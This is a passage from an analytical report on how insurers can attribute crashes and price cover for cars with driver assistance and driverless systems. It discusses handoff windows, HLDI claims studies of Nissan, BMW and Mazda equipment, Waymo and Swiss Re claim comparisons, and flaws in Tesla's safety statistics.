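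Tesla's stated reason is that drivers need time to notice a hazard and take control. That reasoning, like Koopman's objection, applies to a system that switches itself off. A driver who switches it off by braking has already noticed something, but it is unclear how long the danger lasts. Wang and Zhou found that about a quarter of closing conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds, which supports a longer window. But many of the worst cases would still fall inside Tesla's window. Former Tesla employees told Reuters they had seen videos of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on crossings.

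On North American highways from January to October 2025, Tesla counted 142 major collisions in 1,206 million FSD miles, and 2,430 in 11,409 million manual miles in cars with active safety features. The two rates would be equal if a 30-second window moved 104 crashes from the manual count to the FSD count. That would raise the FSD count by 73%, so the window alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the rates, although the comparison has other faults.

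Suppose a driver doing 65 mph on a motorway brakes, which switches off the driver assistance. Twelve seconds and about 350 metres later, the car hits the one in front and an airbag inflates. Under NHTSA's order, the maker has to report this as a crash with the system engaged. Under Tesla's rule, it counts towards the crash rate for manual driving. An insurer with a separate category for the 30 seconds after a handoff would record it as an unprompted handoff.

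None of these answers depends on what happened during the 12 seconds. The software may have steered into a lane that was about to end, so the driver had to force a way back into traffic. Or the driver may have taken over to leave the motorway, then looked down at a phone. Telling these two crashes apart requires a review of the claim.

### Choosing a rule

An insurer can use a fixed time window to assign each crash to the machine or the person, record handoff crashes separately, or review the cause of every claim.

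| Rule | Cost | Consistency | Openness to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | Very low once the insurer has the log | High, but arbitrary near the cutoff | High, because the maker controls when the system switches off |
| Separate handoff entry | Low, but the insurer must also count handoffs | High, with the same problem at the cutoff | Moderate, because the parties can dispute who started the handoff |
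| Causal review | High | Low, because reviewers differ | High when one party holds the evidence |

With a fixed window of five seconds, software that handed back control six seconds before each likely crash would have no crashes on its record. An update that hands back control earlier for good safety reasons would also lower the software's crash count, even if just as many cars crashed. With a separate handoff entry, the insurer would still see those crashes in the handoff record. A maker could still make unprompted handoffs look requested by issuing an alert just as the driver moves to take over. An insurer can limit this by ignoring any request that comes less than a second before the driver's first input.

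A causal review gives the most accurate answer. NAMIC has drafted questions for one, including whether the system was on, whether it told the driver to take control, whether taking control was reasonable, and whether the driver's actions contributed to the crash. Answering them takes an expert who knows what the car's software version could do. If a review cost $1,500 (an invented figure), reviewing every $6,000 claim would add 25% to the cost of those claims. The reviewer also depends on the manufacturer for data. Koopman points to the Benavides case, a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, in which Tesla said it did not have a crash report that the car had in fact sent.

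The best default is to record losses during a handoff under a separate entry, and to review causes only for deaths, serious injuries and claims with missing or contradictory logs. The entry should start at the takeover request or the driver's first input, whichever comes first, and end 30 seconds after the system switches off. If control changes again within that time, the 30 seconds restart and the latest change decides the type of handoff. Thirty seconds is longer than most drivers need to take over, and it matches the federal reports, which makes comparison easier.

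A long window after the system switches off includes crashes that would have happened anyway, but the insurer can subtract them. At 65 mph, a car covers 0.54 miles in 30 seconds, so a million switch-offs lead to about 540,000 miles of driving inside the window. If manual driving outside the window produces 5 claims per million miles, the insurer should expect 2.7 claims inside it. If it finds 10, the handoffs account for the other 7.3. The manual rate should come from similar roads. The insurer should also record how many seconds passed between the switch-off and each crash. If claims between 15 and 30 seconds are no more common than in ordinary manual driving, it can shorten the window to 15 seconds.

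The default 30-second handoff window fails when a loss takes longer to occur. If a driver doesn't respond to warnings, FSD slows the car to a stop, and another vehicle could hit it two minutes later. Claims involving a stationary car therefore need a review whatever the log shows. The default also fails for drivers who change modes constantly. Someone who switches every 40 seconds spends three quarters of the trip inside a handoff window, which leaves little ordinary driving for comparison.

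The most expensive failure is a crash that destroys the device that reports it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said the damage was so severe that it never received data. NHTSA partly avoids this problem by requiring companies to report crashes they learn about from any source, including news stories and lawsuits. An insurer learns of the crash when someone makes a claim, but it may not know which mode the car was in.

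Filing claims without logs under manual driving by default would remove some of the worst crashes from the software's record. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims of $6,000 with complete logs and five claims of $200,000 with none. The five cost $1 million and the other hundred cost $600,000, so classifying the five correctly matters more than classifying all the others. The insurer should record them separately as "unknown" and pay an expert to recover the crash recorder from each wreck. If that fails, it can split the cost between manual and software driving according to how much the car used each on that type of road, and calculate how much the price would change if the software had been driving in all five crashes.

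## What insurance claims show about cars with driver assistance

Insurers need logs to sort claims by driving mode, and they don't have them for most cars. The largest body of claims evidence therefore compares cars by their equipment. It comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a US nonprofit. Its sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), which studies crashes, reports that HLDI's data cover 85% of the country's private passenger vehicles. Insurers fund both organisations entirely, according to Wakeman's (2025) slides, *Vehicle technology & automation from a safety and insurance perspective*. This gives HLDI good data, but its funders also save money whenever a feature is found not to deserve a discount.

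### How HLDI compares cars

HLDI measures exposure in insured vehicle-years and calculates claim frequency separately for each type of cover. Collision cover pays for damage to the at-fault driver's own car. Property damage liability pays for damage the driver causes to other people's vehicles and property, and bodily injury liability pays for injuries to other people. Two further covers pay for injuries to people in the insured car. Emergency braking that stops a car from hitting the one in front should mainly reduce liability claims.

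A car's identification number doesn't show its optional equipment, so the carmaker gives HLDI a list of the cars that have each feature. Cars of the same model and year that aren't on the list are the comparison group. HLDI fits the same kind of Poisson model that insurers use for telematics, with vehicle-years in place of miles. It accounts for the calendar year, the car's model and model year, the state, the number of registered vehicles per square mile, and the driver's age, gender and marital status. Each feature has a variable that equals 1 if the car has it and 0 if it doesn't.

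In HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), cars with basic emergency braking had 2.6% fewer collision claims than similar cars without it (the coefficient is −0.0265, and exp(−0.0265) = 0.974). A second model estimates the feature's effect on the average cost of a claim. Multiplying the two effects gives the change in total claims cost, which HLDI calls overall losses.

HLDI knows what equipment a car has, but not the type of road, the type of crash, or whether a system was on when the car crashed. Not knowing whether the system was on hardly matters for emergency braking, because most drivers leave it on all the time. Level 2 systems work only when the driver switches them on, and drivers vary widely in how often they do. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites a field test in which individual Volvo drivers had the system on for 0.2% to 65% of their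 miles on motorways and similar roads. Owners of 28% of the vehicles with Super Cruise, GM's hands-free system, never used it.

According to Cicchino, interstate highways account for 26% of US miles but only 10% of crashes. If a Level 2 system halved the risk of an interstate crash while it was on, and owners used it for 40% of their interstate miles, total crashes would fall by 10% × 40% × 50%, or 2%. HLDI's first estimate for Nissan's system had a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so HLDI could easily miss a real benefit or harm of that size. A large drop in claims among cars with lane centring probably has some cause other than the lane centring.

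### Nissan's early result

Nissan's ProPILOT Assist adds lane centring to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a set distance from the car ahead. Nissan introduced it as an option on the 2018 Rogue. HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) compared Rogues with and without it, after accounting for their other features. Cars with ProPILOT had 12% fewer property damage liability claims and 43% fewer bodily injury liability claims, but neither result was statistically significant. There was a statistically significant 28% drop in claims under one of the covers for the car's own occupants. ProPILOT cars made up only 2% of the data, or about 9,000 vehicle-years.

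The bulletin's summary concluded that early evidence suggested ProPILOT prevents crashes, but it warned against crediting lane centring. In HLDI's earlier work, systems that warn of lane departures or correct them had not consistently reduced claims, so HLDI saw little reason to expect more from lane centring. It suggested instead that ProPILOT might lead people to use cruise control more. In a field test of a Volvo, drivers had used the Level 2 system three times as much as cruise control alone.

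The cars also differed in price, because Nissan sold ProPILOT only on the most expensive Rogue. Among collision claims of $12,000 or more, the average was $23,629 for Rogues with ProPILOT and $18,954 for Rogues without emergency braking, cruise control or ProPILOT. Smaller claims cost about the same in both groups. HLDI attributed the gap to the higher price of the Rogues with ProPILOT, which makes severe damage and total losses more expensive.

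HLDI repeated the analysis in 2021 with the 2019 model year added. Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer property damage liability claims, a statistically significant difference. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT brought any further reduction, and collision claims barely changed with any of the features. An insurer that had cut its property damage rate by 12% for ProPILOT in 2019 would have been giving a discount for a benefit that did not appear in the later data.

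### BMW and the better brakes

HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) covers 8.0 million vehicle-years of BMW and Mini cars. The table shows how claim frequency for cars with the packages differed from that of cars with none. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Package | Collision | Property damage liability | Bodily injury liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision and lane departure warnings | +1.2% | +2.7% | +6.9% |
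| Warnings and emergency braking | −7.0%* | −12.8%* | −18.9%* |
| The same with adaptive cruise control | −6.7% | −24.7%* | −25.9% |
| The same with lane centring (Driving Assistant Plus) | −8.6%* | −25.0%* | −31.0%* |

Emergency braking reduced these claims, but warnings alone didn't. Adding lane centring changed the property damage figure by less than half a percentage point. When the first results came out, Matt Moore of HLDI, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Benefits from advanced driver assistance systems are growing*, gave a likely reason: the system is meant for freeways, which are safer than other roads, and it only works when the driver switches it on.

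The claims can't show how much of the improvement from 12.8% to 24.7% came from adaptive cruise control, because BMWs with cruise control also had better emergency braking. Cicchino found that cars without cruise control relied on radar alone, and some models braked automatically only at speeds up to 35 mph. Cars with cruise control combined radar with a camera and could brake automatically across the full speed range.

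The injury figures were also unstable. In the first version of the study, HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2019), cars with the cruise control package had 37.4% fewer bodily injury claims and cars with Driving Assistant Plus had 29.2% fewer, which made lane centring look harmful. With 35% more data, the figures became 25.9% and 31.0%, which made it look helpful. The first version had only about 30,000 vehicle-years for the cruise control package, according to Insurance-Canada.ca (2020). If one car in 100 has an injury claim each year (an invented rate), that is 300 claims, and a count that size can easily vary by 10% through chance.

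### Crashes on the roads where drivers use these systems

HLDI's claims include parking bumps and crashes on city streets, where few drivers would have had lane centring on. Cicchino, who works at IIHS, looked for a benefit among the crashes the systems could plausibly prevent. She took police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 for the same Nissan and BMW models, and kept only rear-end crashes in which the study car hit the one ahead and crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane. Her main analysis covered interstates, freeways and other expressways. She estimated miles driven from odometer readings and calculated crashes per mile, accounting for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

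Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile on these roads than Rogues without it, and Rogues that also had ProPILOT had 62% fewer, which made ProPILOT look effective. Cicchino then ran the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where few drivers would switch ProPILOT on. At those speeds its lane centring works only behind another car. The table compares Rogues with ProPILOT to Rogues with only the matching crash avoidance feature, which was emergency braking for rear-end crashes and lane departure prevention for lane departures.

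| Crash type and road | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, expressways | 0.74 | 0.55–1.00 |
| Rear-end, 35 mph or less | 0.57 | 0.41–0.80 |
| Lane departure, expressways | 0.75 | 0.56–1.00 |
| Lane departure, 35 mph or less | 0.69 | 0.51–0.93 |
| Lane departure, expressways in the dark | 0.57 | 0.35–0.94 |

The apparent benefit was at least as large on slow roads, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. Headlights may explain part of it. Rogues of that age had poorly rated headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and IIHS reports that better-rated headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%. The gap in the dark was 43%, so headlights probably don't explain all of it. People who paid for ProPILOT may also have driven more carefully, or on different roads.

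Dividing the expressway ratio by the slow-road ratio does not reliably correct for this, because Cicchino had only each group's total mileage, with no split by type of road. For rear-end crashes, the division gives 0.74 ÷ 0.57, or 1.3, which would suggest that ProPILOT raised the crash rate on expressways by 30%. But the same pattern would appear if ProPILOT owners did more of their driving on expressways, since they would have more crashes there and fewer on slow roads. The numbers were also small, with 73 rear-end crashes by ProPILOT cars on expressways and 54 on slow roads.

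For BMWs, Cicchino studied only lane departure crashes, because the difference in braking prevented a fair comparison of rear-end crashes. Cars with Driving Assistant Plus had a rate ratio of 0.89 compared with cars that had lane departure prevention alone. The confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 1.17, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about a sixth. She fairly concluded that there is no convincing evidence of a safety benefit, but these data don't rule one out.

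### Mazda's newer equipment

HLDI's Mazda bulletin, which IIHS announced in March 2026, covers 11.3 million vehicle-years and more recent cars. None of its packages includes lane centring, so it is evidence only about the equipment that usually comes with Level 2 systems. Each row of the table adds the named features to those in the rows above it. Asterisks again mark significant results.

| Added features | Collision claims | Collision cost | Property damage claims | Property damage cost |
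|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front emergency braking, collision warning | −3%* | about 0% | −13%* | −10%* |
| Adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning, automatic high beams | −4%* | +2% | −16%* | −14%* |
| Lane departure prevention | −5%* | −3%* | −19%* | −21%* |
| Front braking that also detects pedestrians | −16%* | −14% | −30%* | −33%* |
| Driver Attention Alert | −13%* | −14% | −23%* | −27%* |
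| Rear emergency braking | −17%* | −11% | −39%* | −37%* |

Basic emergency braking cut collision claims by 3% but didn't reduce their total cost, because the average claim became 4% more expensive. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) gives two reasons for the increase. Crashes often damage the sensors, which are expensive to replace, and the systems mainly prevent slow, cheap crashes, so the remaining ones cost more on average. An insurer that based its collision discount on the number of claims would therefore charge less without paying out less.

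The largest single reduction in collision claims came with the newer front braking, which HLDI expected to work better at higher speeds. This estimate is much less precise than the one for the basic version because Mazda made the newer braking standard from the 2019 model year, leaving HLDI few newer cars without it for comparison. The confidence interval runs from about 7% to 25% fewer collision claims, compared with 1.5% to 3.7% fewer for the basic version.

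Driver Attention Alert, which tells tired or distracted drivers to take a break, brought no further reduction. It starts working only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph, so it may rarely have been active. Rear emergency braking, by contrast, prevents the parking bumps that make up most claims.

### The objection that these systems are old

The cars in the Nissan and BMW studies were five to eleven years old by 2024, and Cicchino acknowledges that their lane-centring systems were early designs. Slides presented in June 2025 at NAIC, the US insurance regulators' association, similarly label the pooled results for crash avoidance features as mainly first-generation. The age of the systems may matter, since in the Mazda results a newer generation of braking did much better than the old one.

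Better lane centring on expressways could still prevent only a small share of all crashes. Cicchino reports that only 6% of police-reported US crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates. A system that was on half the time and prevented every one of them while on would cut total crashes by 3%. Emergency braking would have prevented some of those crashes anyway. This limit applies to hands-free systems that work only on mapped highways. It doesn't apply to Tesla's FSD, which also drives on city streets, so the Nissan and BMW results are weak evidence for or against FSD.

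Little public claims data exists on newer systems. HLDI's Nissan bulletin describes a 2017 study of the Tesla Model S, which found that collision claims fell 13% after a software update that added Autopilot and other features. HLDI couldn't tell which software each car was running, so it compared periods before and after the update. Cicchino cites a 2022 study by Leslie and colleagues that compared GM cars with and without Super Cruise and found no meaningful difference in rear-end or lane departure crashes on expressways.

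GM now has far more data. GM (2026) reported that nearly 750,000 vehicles had driven 1 billion hands-free miles. At the illustrative rate used earlier, 5 claims per million miles, that distance would produce 5,000 claims, enough to estimate the claim rate per hands-free mile fairly precisely. But each vehicle has averaged only about 1,300 hands-free miles since the system launched, so even a large effect would be hard to see in claims per vehicle-year.

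Tesla Insurance Co., which writes Tesla's California policies, had direct loss ratios above 115 in both 2024 and 2025, meaning claims cost it more than $1.15 for every dollar of premium (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Premiums Soared in 2025 With Loss Ratios Worse Than Industry*, 2026). Those ratios could reflect low prices, expensive repairs or bad driving, and they don't separate miles driven with driver assistance on, so they don't clearly show its effect either.

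The other gap in the claims data is rare, severe crashes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report by US crash investigators, covers two fatal collisions in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Two crashes are too few to establish a rate, but they show how expensive claims from hands-free driving can be, which a count of claims would miss.

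### Which equipment earns a discount

Front emergency braking has the strongest case for a discount. It cut property damage liability claims by 8% on Nissans and 13% on BMWs and Mazdas, but made no meaningful difference to Mazda's collision costs, so the discount should apply to liability cover. Suppose a car's $300 pure premium consists of $120 for collision, $100 for property damage and $80 for bodily injury. Using Mazda's basic figures, property damage falls by $10 and bodily injury by about $7 (9% fewer claims at the same average cost), which reduces the total by about 6%, to $283.

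Newer front braking and rear emergency braking justify a larger discount. With Mazda's fullest package, the 37% cut in property damage costs alone would take $37 off the same $300. Blind spot detection with rear cross-traffic alert also justifies a discount, since it cut Mazda's property damage costs by 9% and collision costs by 2%. Curve-adaptive headlights cut property damage costs by 5% and left collision costs unchanged. The results so far don't justify a discount for Driver Attention Alert or Traffic Sign Recognition, which displays speed limits and other signs.

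The effect of adaptive cruise control is harder to determine. HLDI found no benefit on the Rogue, but a companion study of other Nissans found 8% fewer property damage claims and 17% fewer bodily injury claims. On BMWs, its effect is hard to separate from that of better brakes. An insurer can reasonably discount a package that includes cruise control based on that package's claims, without knowing which feature reduced them.

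These discounts suit optional equipment. Once a feature is standard on a model, that model's claims record already reflects it, so an insurer that rates by model would give the discount twice.

Lane centring does not yet justify an equipment discount. If people who buy Nissan's ProPILOT crash less, an insurer can charge them less whatever the cause, as it can with drivers who volunteer to have their driving tracked. But if Nissan fitted ProPILOT to every Rogue, the discount would go to every Rogue owner, including those who never switch it on.

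## Comparing loss rates per mile in human and machine control

HLDI can't isolate the effect of lane centring because it doesn't know when the system was on. Waymo does know who is driving its cars, and it has run them under three kinds of control: a trained specialist drives by hand, the software drives while a specialist watches and can take over, or the software drives with no one at the wheel. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) compared the liability claims from each. Three of its six authors worked for Waymo and three for Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers).

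The data cover San Francisco and Phoenix from January 2018 to August 2023. The researchers counted a claim if it had led to a payment or probably would, which leaves out crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. The human benchmark comes from Swiss Re's records of private cars, with more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles, and includes only claims from cars registered in the zip codes where Waymo operated. The researchers converted Swiss Re's car-years to miles using the average annual mileage per vehicle in each state. The split of Waymo's miles between the two cities differed by mode, so each mode has its own benchmark with the same split.

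The table gives claims per million miles, with 95% confidence intervals for Waymo in brackets.

| Who was in control | Miles | Type of claim | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist driving by hand | 14.4 million | Property damage | 2.22 (1.52–3.13) | 3.34 |
| | | Bodily injury | 0.55 (0.24–1.09) | 1.01 |
| Software, specialist watching | 35.2 million | Property damage | 0.17 (0.06–0.37) | 3.17 |
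| | | Bodily injury | 0.09 (0.02–0.25) | 1.09 |
| Software, no one at the wheel | 3.9 million | Property damage | 0.78 (0.16–2.27) | 3.26 |
| | | Bodily injury | 0 (0–0.95) | 1.11 |

The driverless miles produced three property damage claims and no injury claims, compared with about 13 and four expected at the benchmark rates. If the true injury rate equaled the benchmark, 3.9 million miles would pass without an injury claim only about 1.4% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because a true rate of 0.95 injury claims per million miles, only 14% below the benchmark, would also fit the data.

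When driving manually, Waymo's specialists had 34% fewer property damage claims than the benchmark. They may be better drivers than the public, or their cars and routes may be safer. So part of the gap between Waymo's software and ordinary drivers probably has nothing to do with the software. The driverless cars' rate ratio for property damage is 0.24 against the benchmark and 0.35 against the specialists' manual driving. With only three driverless claims, the interval around the second ratio runs from about 0.1 to 1.1.

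Some of the researchers' choices make the comparison less favorable to Waymo. Its cars mostly stayed off freeways, where crashes are less frequent, but the benchmark includes freeway miles because Swiss Re's records don't show where a crash happened. The researchers also used the higher of two estimates of annual mileage, which lowers the human claim rate.

### Supervision by specialists and by owners

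Software with a specialist watching has the lowest claim rates in the table. Those rates don't show that a private owner supervising a Tesla deserves an even larger discount than a driverless taxi, because both the supervisor and the software are different.

Waymo's specialists are trained, work under strict safety guidelines and watch the road as their job. Owners get no such training, and many buy the software to make driving less effort. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony of supervising a Level 2 system can make drivers less attentive, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

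Waymo also designed its software to drive without anyone, so the specialist only has to catch the few errors that remain. If the software causes 0.78 property damage claims per million miles alone and 0.17 with a specialist, the specialist prevents about 78% of them. This estimate is rough because the two intervals overlap and the roads may have differed. If a weaker system would cause 20 claims per million miles unsupervised, a supervisor who prevented 78% of them would leave 4.4, which is worse than the human benchmark. An owner would have to prevent about 84% to match that benchmark. The insurer therefore needs the claim rate of the particular software with its typical owners, which can't be derived from Waymo's figures.

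### Larger studies of driverless cars

Swiss Re and Waymo repeated the comparison in 2024 with 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the human benchmark. Against a second benchmark of recent car models with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The larger mileage made the result much firmer than the 2023 result, although Waymo still had only nine property damage claims and two injury claims.

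The 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS uses Waymo's mileage but not its insurance records. They read the description of each crash in the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They compared Waymo's rate of these crashes with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding interstates and freeways from both. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles. The rate ratio was 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

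The ratio varies a lot between cities:

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.03 |

Austin's figure is based on only two crashes, too few to be useful, but San Francisco's is based on 25 and needs an explanation. Teoh and colleagues note that Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco County, while the human figures cover a much wider area that includes Oakland. If the city has more crashes per mile than the surrounding region, the true ratio there is lower than 0.65. Phoenix's ratio may instead be too low, because Arizona drivers must report crashes with $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

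The crash ratio probably understates the saving on liability cover. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo to be the main contributor, or possibly the main contributor, in only 10 of the 64 crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's rate of running into the car ahead was 91% lower than the human rate, while its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower. A liability insurer pays mainly for the first kind of crash. An insurer that also covers damage to the robotaxi pays for the second kind too, at least until it recovers the money from the other driver.

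The injury ratio needs the opposite correction. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but 31 of its 64 cars involved in crashes had nobody inside. Of the empty cars, 81% were in crashes that caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the occupied ones. Empty cars save money for an insurer of robotaxis, but a privately owned car would nearly always have its owner on board, so the same software would probably lead to more injury claims per mile.

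Waymo's newest figures, published in September 2026, cover more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo puts the reduction at 841 injury crashes, which implies about 1,030 expected and 185 actual. That is 3.8 per million miles for people and 0.7 for Waymo, roughly two and a half times the rates in the IIHS study, probably because Waymo's researchers add an estimate of the crashes that people never report to the police. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is still almost the same, at 0.18 in Waymo's figures and 0.19 in the IIHS study. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page also gave an 82% reduction, based on 544 fewer crashes, so the ratio has held steady as the mileage has grown.

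David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepted that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but added that federal data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other driverless companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their cars' crash rates, and an underwriter who applied Waymo's ratio to those cars would be guessing.

Insurers are more cautious. According to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, the insurance trade association NAMIC wants credible loss data on frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before insurers rate automated miles differently from human ones. Brett Odom, a vice president at NAMIC, has said that underwriting "has always been rooted in human driver behavior". For Waymo, the Swiss Re studies largely meet the request on frequency and causation,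 since they count claims that led to a payment. The 2023 study reports no claim costs, so the request for severity data still stands. For supervised systems in private cars, there is no comparable public count of claims by driving mode.

### Tesla's claim of ten times safer

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer, and the chair of its board repeated the figure at a shareholder meeting that November. At the same meeting, chief executive Elon Musk used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes, or about a seventh as many. Reuters examined the method behind these figures with 11 traffic-safety researchers in May 2026.

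The largest fault was that Tesla counted different kinds of crash on each side. For its own cars, it counted crashes in which an airbag inflated. For everyone else, it used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include many milder ones. At Reuters' request, Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation using airbag crashes on both sides, since the federal data also had a category for these. He found that Teslas with driver assistance on travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, and two other researchers who checked his work agreed. This raised the rate ratio from Tesla's 0.1 to about 0.33.

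Benedetti warned that even this doesn't mean FSD is three times safer than the average driver. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars from almost every maker have emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes. The data also included Autopilot, Tesla's older system for highways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla removed Autopilot from its figures in November 2025, but its website still compares airbag crashes with tow-truck crashes to support its sevenfold claim. If that mismatch inflates the newer figure as much as it inflated the old one, the corrected figure would be a little over two.

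Tesla's data have gaps too. According to the Office of Senator Markey, Tesla concedes in its safety report that poor mobile reception and crash damage can affect which events it captures. NHTSA doesn't require carmakers to report the miles their systems drive, so it can't calculate its own rates per mile. The Dutch vehicle regulator RDW, which approved FSD in 2026, told Reuters that it had not relied on Tesla's statistics. It tested the system itself on tracks and public roads but won't publish how it measured safety (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026, *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*).

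Some of Tesla's published comparisons are much better than its slogan. Its 2025 comparison of FSD and manual miles on North American highways uses the same make of car, the same broad type of road and the same kind of crash for both. The rates were 0.12 major collisions per million FSD miles and 0.21 per million manual miles, a ratio of 0.55.

That is a reasonable starting point for an underwriter, but the highway figure that Lemonade cited from Tesla's data, a 14% reduction, gives a ratio of 0.86. The gap may come from differences in the period or the kind of collision, but outsiders can't tell because Tesla keeps the underlying crash data secret.

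### Correcting for where the miles were driven

Drivers choose when to switch on a supervised system. Reuters reports that Tesla's data show drivers use FSD mostly on highways, and that research finds drivers often avoid such systems in complicated traffic. These choices alone can make the software look safer than it is.

Suppose that the software makes no difference at all. On motorways, there is 1 crash per million miles whether the person or the software is driving, and in towns there are 4. Owners use the software mainly on motorways, so 90% of engaged miles are there, compared with 30% of manual miles. The overall rates are:

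engaged: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles

manual: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 crashes per million miles

Dividing 1.3 by 3.1 gives 0.42, so the software appears to prevent 58% of crashes although it prevents none. The comparison is confounded because road type affects both the use of the software and the chance of a crash.

The invented rates aren't far from real ones. In Cicchino's figures, the crash rate per mile on interstates is about a third of the rate on other roads. A system with no effect on safety, used on interstates 90% of the time, would have about 0.47 times the crash rate of the average US mile. The effect of road type would probably be smaller for airbag crashes, since high-speed crashes are more often severe. But a few other modest biases, such as newer cars and more careful owners, could lower the ratio from 0.47 to the 0.33 that Benedetti calculated.

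To remove the effect of road type, the insurer asks how many crashes the engaged miles would have produced at the manual rates. In the example, 10 million engaged miles consist of 9 million on motorways and 1 million in towns. At the manual rates, they would produce 9 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 13 crashes. The actual number is also 13, so the corrected ratio is 13 ÷ 13 = 1, which is the right answer. As a formula:

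corrected ratio = actual engaged crashes ÷ sum over road types of (engaged miles × manual crash rate)

The insurer needs the engaged miles and the manual crash rate for each type of road, but only the total number of engaged crashes. This helps when there are too few engaged crashes to split by road type.

The choice of weights matters if the software helps more on some roads than on others. Suppose it cuts the motorway rate from 1 to 0.8 and the town rate from 4 to 2. With the same mileage as before, the uncorrected ratio is 0.92 ÷ 3.1, or 0.30. Weighted by the engaged miles, it is 0.92 ÷ 1.3, or 0.71. Weighted by the manual miles, it is 1.64 ÷ 3.1, or 0.53. Both corrected ratios are valid, but an insurer pricing the miles its customers already drive with the software on should use 0.71. The 0.53 would apply if owners used the software on the roads where they now drive by hand. If the insurer's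 data are good enough, it should charge 0.8 of the manual rate on motorways and 0.5 of the manual rate in towns, so that the price stays right when a customer's mix of roads changes.

The IIHS study provides real figures for this test, by city instead of road type. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, where human drivers crash most often. At the human crash rates for each city, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 192 crashes, and it had 64. Correcting for city only changes the ratio from 0.32 to 0.33, so Waymo's overall advantage doesn't come from its choice of cities.

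Reweighting corrects only for differences that the log records. Towns contain both empty side streets and busy junctions, and if a driver switches the software off before each junction, the harder miles are logged as manual. Splitting towns into finer road types would help, until some types have too few crashes to give a usable manual rate.

### What else has to match

The best comparison for a car under machine control is the same car in manual mode. If that isn't possible, the comparison cars should have the same age and safety equipment. In HLDI's Mazda study, the fullest safety package cut property damage claims by 39%. Suppose a car with a self-driving system has half the property damage claims of the average car, but would have 39% fewer even without the system. The ratio of claims with the system to claims without it is then 0.5 ÷ 0.61, or 0.82.

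Drivers are harder to match. Waymo's specialists, driving with the software off, had 34% fewer property damage claims than the benchmark, so a difference in drivers alone may produce a ratio of 0.66. An insurer can run the same check on private owners by comparing how often FSD subscribers and other Tesla owners crash per manual mile on the same types of road. If subscribers crash 20% less when driving manually (an invented figure), a ratio of 0.5 between their loss rate on FSD and other owners' manual loss rate becomes 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.63. The check doesn't work for customers who rarely drive manually, and Lemonade has many of them. Their claims from before they subscribed are the next best evidence.

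Weather and light also influence when drivers use the software. NHTSA is investigating at least nine FSD incidents, one of them fatal, in which the system failed in poor visibility such as fog or sun glare. If owners tend to switch FSD off in fog, those miles are counted as manual driving. An insurer that logs time and position can look up the weather for each trip, and should do so for both modes. Crash records don't help without mileage for the same conditions. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. They had no mileage by time of day, so the gap could mean that Waymo drives more at night.

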